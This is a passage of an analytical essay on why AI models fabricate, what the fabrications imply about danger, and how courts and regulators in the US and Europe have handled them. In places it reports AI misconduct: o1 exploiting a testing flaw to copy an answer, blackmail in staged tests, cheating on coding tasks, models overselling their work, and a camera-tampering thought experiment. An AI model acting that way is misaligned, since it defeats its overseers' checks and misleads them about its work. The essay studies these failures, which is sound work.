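People who agree about why models fabricate can still disagree about how dangerous the models are, and even one person can draw different conclusions from the same diagnosis. In October 2024 Yann LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He argued that AI systems lack several things a house cat has, including a mental model of the physical world and the ability to plan. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he made the same diagnosis but said it "might be dangerous" that companies were building agents, systems that take actions, when almost none of them could predict what their actions would do.

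LeCun's views are consistent, because a program can be far too limited to seize power and still delete a hospital's records. How much harm an unreliable system does depends largely on what people let it do and whether anyone checks its work, and the cause of its errors doesn't determine either of these.

### Four views of the danger

Scott Alexander complains in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* about people who say that hallucinations "prove AIs are too dumb to be dangerous". Few people defend exactly that claim in print. LeCun comes closest, though he argued from missing world models rather than fabrication. An opinion piece in China Daily (2026) argues instead that when a chatbot alarms its user, it has only produced likely words, as its designers intended, so its replies are "not inherently dangerous".

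In a New York Times essay excerpted in OODA Loop's *Will A.I. Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (2024), the journalist Julia Angwin wrote that the question was no longer whether AI would take over the world but whether it was "too stupid and unreliable to be useful". In a post announcing the essay, she said it was time to start worrying about AI staying as dumb as it was.

Fabrication doesn't show that a model is weak at other tasks, because some tasks give it feedback on its errors and others don't. A model gets no sign that a book title it invented is wrong, but when it tries to break into a computer, it gets immediate feedback and can try again. Fabrication should therefore limit hacking much less than it limits legal research. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a 2024 hacking test in which the server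 that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned its surroundings, found a flaw in the testing software and used it to copy the answer. OpenAI's later o4-mini still got more than three-quarters of SimpleQA's questions wrong. Even the writer Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if AI companies carry on as they are.

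Gary Marcus draws a darker conclusion from the same deficit. At a conference in December 2025, covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he said that "you can't really align" language models, noting that they lack world models. Models hallucinate even when developers tell them not to, and they also harm people, or at least might, despite instructions not to. He called for "a much stronger solution to the alignment problem", as Yudkowsky would.

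But obeying "don't hallucinate" requires a model to detect gaps in its own knowledge, while obeying "don't harm people" requires it to recognize harm. A model could fail at the first and still manage the second. Detecting gaps can be hard, since Cheang and colleagues found a class of errors that barely differ from correct answers inside the model. Hallucination would be better evidence of general disobedience if the model could have complied and didn't, but that is the control reading, which Marcus doesn't hold. He could make a stronger case that the deficit is dangerous by using the argument LeCun made at Brown. A system that misjudges the state of the world can't reliably avoid doing harm, whatever its instructions. The claim that models can't avoid fabricating is also too strong. GPT-5 scored better once a prompt stated the penalty for errors, and GPT-6 Astra gave about half as many wrong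 answers as the model before it.

Alexander, like Yudkowsky and Soares, worries about the gap between what training rewards and what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the two sometimes overlap, as when a model sounds friendly to someone who wants a friendly listener. But they expect differences that look small today to have huge consequences in smarter systems.

Fabrication is not enough evidence for this step, because an invented citation is one bad answer, while the disaster they fear requires a system that pursues an unintended aim through many actions. The memo from MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, has better evidence for that. It lists signs that AI is hard to control, such as blackmail in staged tests, cheating on coding problems and models that oversell their work, but doesn't mention hallucination.

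Recent reductions in fabrication don't refute them either. An invented book title is easy to check, so if developers couldn't remove that failure, they would probably struggle to remove failures like the camera tampering in ARC's thought experiment. Removing fabrication would be much weaker evidence that they can solve alignment, because graders can look up whether a book exists but can't check for tampering the same way.

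Kalai and colleagues' diagnosis is the most hopeful of the four, since its remedy is to penalize wrong answers in tests. It is a version of the control reading, and its mechanism is close to Alexander's. Kalai and colleagues differ from Alexander mainly in how hard they expect the problem to be. The remedy depends on graders who know the right answer, so their optimism is reasonable for questions about birthdays and software packages but not for questions that graders can't answer.

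### Why a cure could make AI more dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system that makes things up can't design a moon rocket, because the work takes long chains of reasoning with very few errors. This unreliability might hold AI back for years, or it might be the last obstacle before a critical threshold, and one clever fix could remove it. They don't claim to know which, and they say it matters little to their argument because they expect someone to build more reliable systems eventually.

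In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagreed about how fast models could become reliable. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described a "capability-reliability gap". Models can do many tasks some of the time, but making them dependable usually takes slow learning inside real organizations. Cotra suspected that the gap came from one or two missing capabilities, especially noticing and correcting one's own errors. Once models reached human level at those, they might become reliable without such slow learning. Narayanan thought slow progress more likely but conceded that it wasn't "logically required".

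Cotra's version worries people because an agent that gets better at catching its own errors can complete much longer tasks without learning any new facts about the world. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the task unless it is fixed. If errors are independent and the agent fixes none of them, it succeeds 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, of the time. If it learns to fix nine in ten, the rate of ruinous errors falls to 0.01% per step and it succeeds about 95% of the time. With 5,000 steps, the same improvement raises its success rate from under 1% to about 61%.

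An ignorance signal that controls a model's output would provide part of this ability. A regulator who demands less fabrication may therefore also get agents that can work alone for longer. The same ability can also improve safety, because an agent that detects its own uncertainty can stop and ask someone. Whether it does depends on how its developer trains it to use the signal.

### Remedies for a deficit

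If fabrication reflects a missing capability, the lasting remedy is a different kind of system. Marcus calls language models a "dress rehearsal" for artificial general intelligence, and he thinks their faults are built into the technology. In May 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that in the meantime, systems should undergo an outside safety review before wide deployment, modeled on how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

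The other stopgaps are human checking and limits on use. In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says he thinks the consequences of errors explain much of where agents work well, which suggests where to set those limits. A tool that writes a research report is more useful than one that shops online, partly because a reader can discard a bad paragraph, but a purchase takes effect in the world. Low stakes per error aren't a complete guide, though, because small errors add up. In *Slopworld 2035*, a fictional scenario, the wide use of mediocre AI makes life worse without any superintelligence. One apartment building is designed without a boiler room, and its flats have permanent black mold.

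Courts have been trying human checking as a remedy since 2023, with discouraging results. In May 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz apologized to a New York court for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented, as Fortune's *Prone to hallucinations and bias* (2023) recounts. He said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could make things up. The court later fined the lawyers involved and their firm $5,000. Within days of the apology, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order against unchecked AI text in filings.

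Few lawyers could plausibly say that now, yet the problem continues. Masnick (2026) reports that in June 2026 a court rebuked lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who had cited fake cases. Their corrected brief contained more fake cases. Three months later, according to Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse*, a federal judge in Florida called a company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst".

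These judges did not need to determine why the model fabricated citations, because a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations, whether they come from a chatbot or a trainee. The rule is easy to apply, but it puts the whole burden on the user. It also works only where someone has a duty to check and a judge or opponent is likely to notice errors. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no such duty, and no one else is likely to notice if the answer is wrong.

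### Remedies for a control failure

If models fabricate despite internal signs that they lack the answer, outsiders need to learn about those signs. An honesty test would compare what a model states with what it represents internally. Only the developer can read a closed model's hidden states, so such a test depends on disclosure. For example, a company could publish how well probes predict its model's errors and how often the model answers without hedging when the probes predict an error.

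Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about most things, but both wanted more transparency about how AI companies use their own systems internally. Their reasoning also applies to hallucination. Narayanan pointed out that disclosure restricts companies much less than a ban on releasing powerful open models would, and asked why anyone would push for the ban if they couldn't achieve disclosure. He also wants researchers to measure reliability separately from capability.

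Slower deployment is harder to justify by fabrication alone. The MIRI memo points to proposals for a coordinated halt, but it bases them on the danger of superintelligence. Fabrication better supports a narrower delay, where a company withholds a model from medical or legal use until it has shown that the model's warnings affect its answers.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposed a standard that could work under either diagnosis. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. An error that no current system could have detected would not violate the standard. Institutions would test systems before and after release, without having to settle what a model believes.

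The standard would also rise as systems improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than its predecessor without losing accuracy. After that, a developer whose model knew as much as the older Gemini and erred as often would struggle to argue that the extra errors were unavoidable. Evans and colleagues worried most that political interests could capture the institutions that decide what is true and use them for censorship. Limiting the standard at first to plain facts, such as whether a court case exists, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

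### Defamation in the United States and Germany

Liability for defamation in the United States depends on whether the defendant was at fault, so the cause of a fabrication could affect the outcome of a case. It hardly mattered in the best-known case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary containing a false accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. Walters sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

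Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* lists the judge's three grounds for ruling against Walters. First, a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had received repeated warnings, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

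Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent errors industry-leading. Goldman thought the suit was terrible, but notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court then judges it.

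The decision in Walters v OpenAI relied heavily on OpenAI's warnings to users. AEI, an American think tank, sees this as an incentive for companies to disclose their products' faults. But readers can't tell from a general disclaimer which answers to doubt, and Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, questions whether courts will give disclaimers the same weight as people come to trust AI more. In England, she adds, a claim like Walters's might instead fail because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm, which is hard to show when only one person read the statement and didn't believe it.

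A second American case has gone further. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots falsely stated, among other things, that he had a criminal record and had been accused of raping a minor. He lists 22 such outputs from August to October 2025, all after he had sent two complaint letters to Google's legal department. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At that stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so her ruling doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong.

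Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because the court in that case had evidence of the warnings the reader saw, and she had none. Starbuck also says he told Google about the problem in advance. As a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. A company that ignores specific complaints is in a weaker position than one that knows only that its product sometimes makes mistakes.

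Starbuck alleges that the chatbot itself admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and to having shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he called a habitual source of lies. Adams replied that she couldn't rule out, before any evidence had come in, that the system could examine its own programming and report on it accurately.

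That may be right as a matter of procedure, but the admissions are poor evidence. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations, and a confident, exact figure is typical of fabrication. The research on ignorance signals gives no reason to think a model can report its maker's motives. Google's records would be far better evidence on both points.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Munich ruling of May 2026 that took a different approach. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, one of which had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. German law usually holds a search engine liable only after someone has notified it of a clear violation, because search engines merely point to other people's pages. The court held Google directly liable because the overview made assertions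 that appeared on none of the pages it cited. It treated the statements as Google's own because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answer themselves, because the overview carried no visible warning. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other laws, and the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich order is an interim injunction, which requires Google to stop and can be granted without proof of carelessness. Under such a rule, the outcome doesn't depend on whether a capability deficit or a control failure caused the error.

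### Accuracy under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to Austria's regulator in April 2024 that ChatGPT's fabrications broke this law.

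A second complaint concerns a worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. ChatGPT invented the crimes, but according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), it gave his home town and number of sons correctly. The GDPR obliges a company to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, and noyb wants Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, fine-tune the model to be accurate about Holmen, and pay a fine.

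OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT may be wrong helped it win in Georgia, but noyb argues that the same kind of statement amounts to an admission that the model can't comply with the law.

The choice of remedy depends on the diagnosis more than the complaint suggests. Fine-tuning a model on the facts about Holmen treats the error as missing knowledge, and no company could do that for everyone. Training the model to decline questions about people it doesn't recognize would protect Holmen and millions of others without storing more data about them. In practice, search solved his problem. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* quotes OpenAI's reply that the complaint relates to a version of ChatGPT since improved with online search, and reports noyb's statement that the false story no longer appears. The Irish regulator has since taken over the case, which noyb still listed as pending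 in November 2026.

### If a developer could have read the warning

None of these rulings depended on what a model's hidden states contained. If a plaintiff could show that those states contained a readable sign that the model lacked the relevant knowledge when it invented an accusation, and that the developer had done nothing with that sign, would this change what the developer should have foreseen? The analysis that follows is not settled law.

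An unused signal would supply what Walters's case lacked. Cason held that knowing a model can make mistakes isn't negligence. An unused signal would show, more specifically, that errors were likely on an identifiable kind of question, such as those about unfamiliar names, and that the developer had a way to prevent some of them. Something similar came up in *Walters* itself, where OpenAI's expert testified, according to the ABA Journal, that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". That helped OpenAI because Riehl could see them, but a plaintiff with his own expert could have asked why a system that produced such warnings went on to make the accusation.

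A developer would answer that acting on the signal costs too much. American courts sometimes weigh this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers that accuse a named person of a crime, of which 900 are true and 100 false. If it abstained as selectively as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, it would withhold about 73 false accusations and 243 true ones. The precaution is worth taking if a false accusation does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a true one does good. That seems likely when the accused is a private person like Holmen. It is much less likely for errors about the release dates of songs.

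The deficit reading would then give developers a defense, because they have little usable warning of an error that looks like recall inside the model. Lawyers and their experts would have to argue in each case over which kind of error had occurred, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers.

The signal would probably matter less in defamation suits by public figures. Adams notes that actual malice has to exist in the minds of the people responsible for a publication, so a pattern in a model's hidden states wouldn't count as the company's knowledge. An engineer's knowledge might count if the engineer saw the signal and dismissed it.

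If only a warning that someone has read can prove malice, companies have an incentive not to look for one. Negligence law partly corrects for this, because liability depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, and researchers have been publishing ways to read such warnings since 2022. A duty to test and disclose would correct for it more directly.

Fault would matter more than it did in *Walters* if a case involved a serious injury and a user who believed the answer. The lawsuit reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* may be such a case. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.
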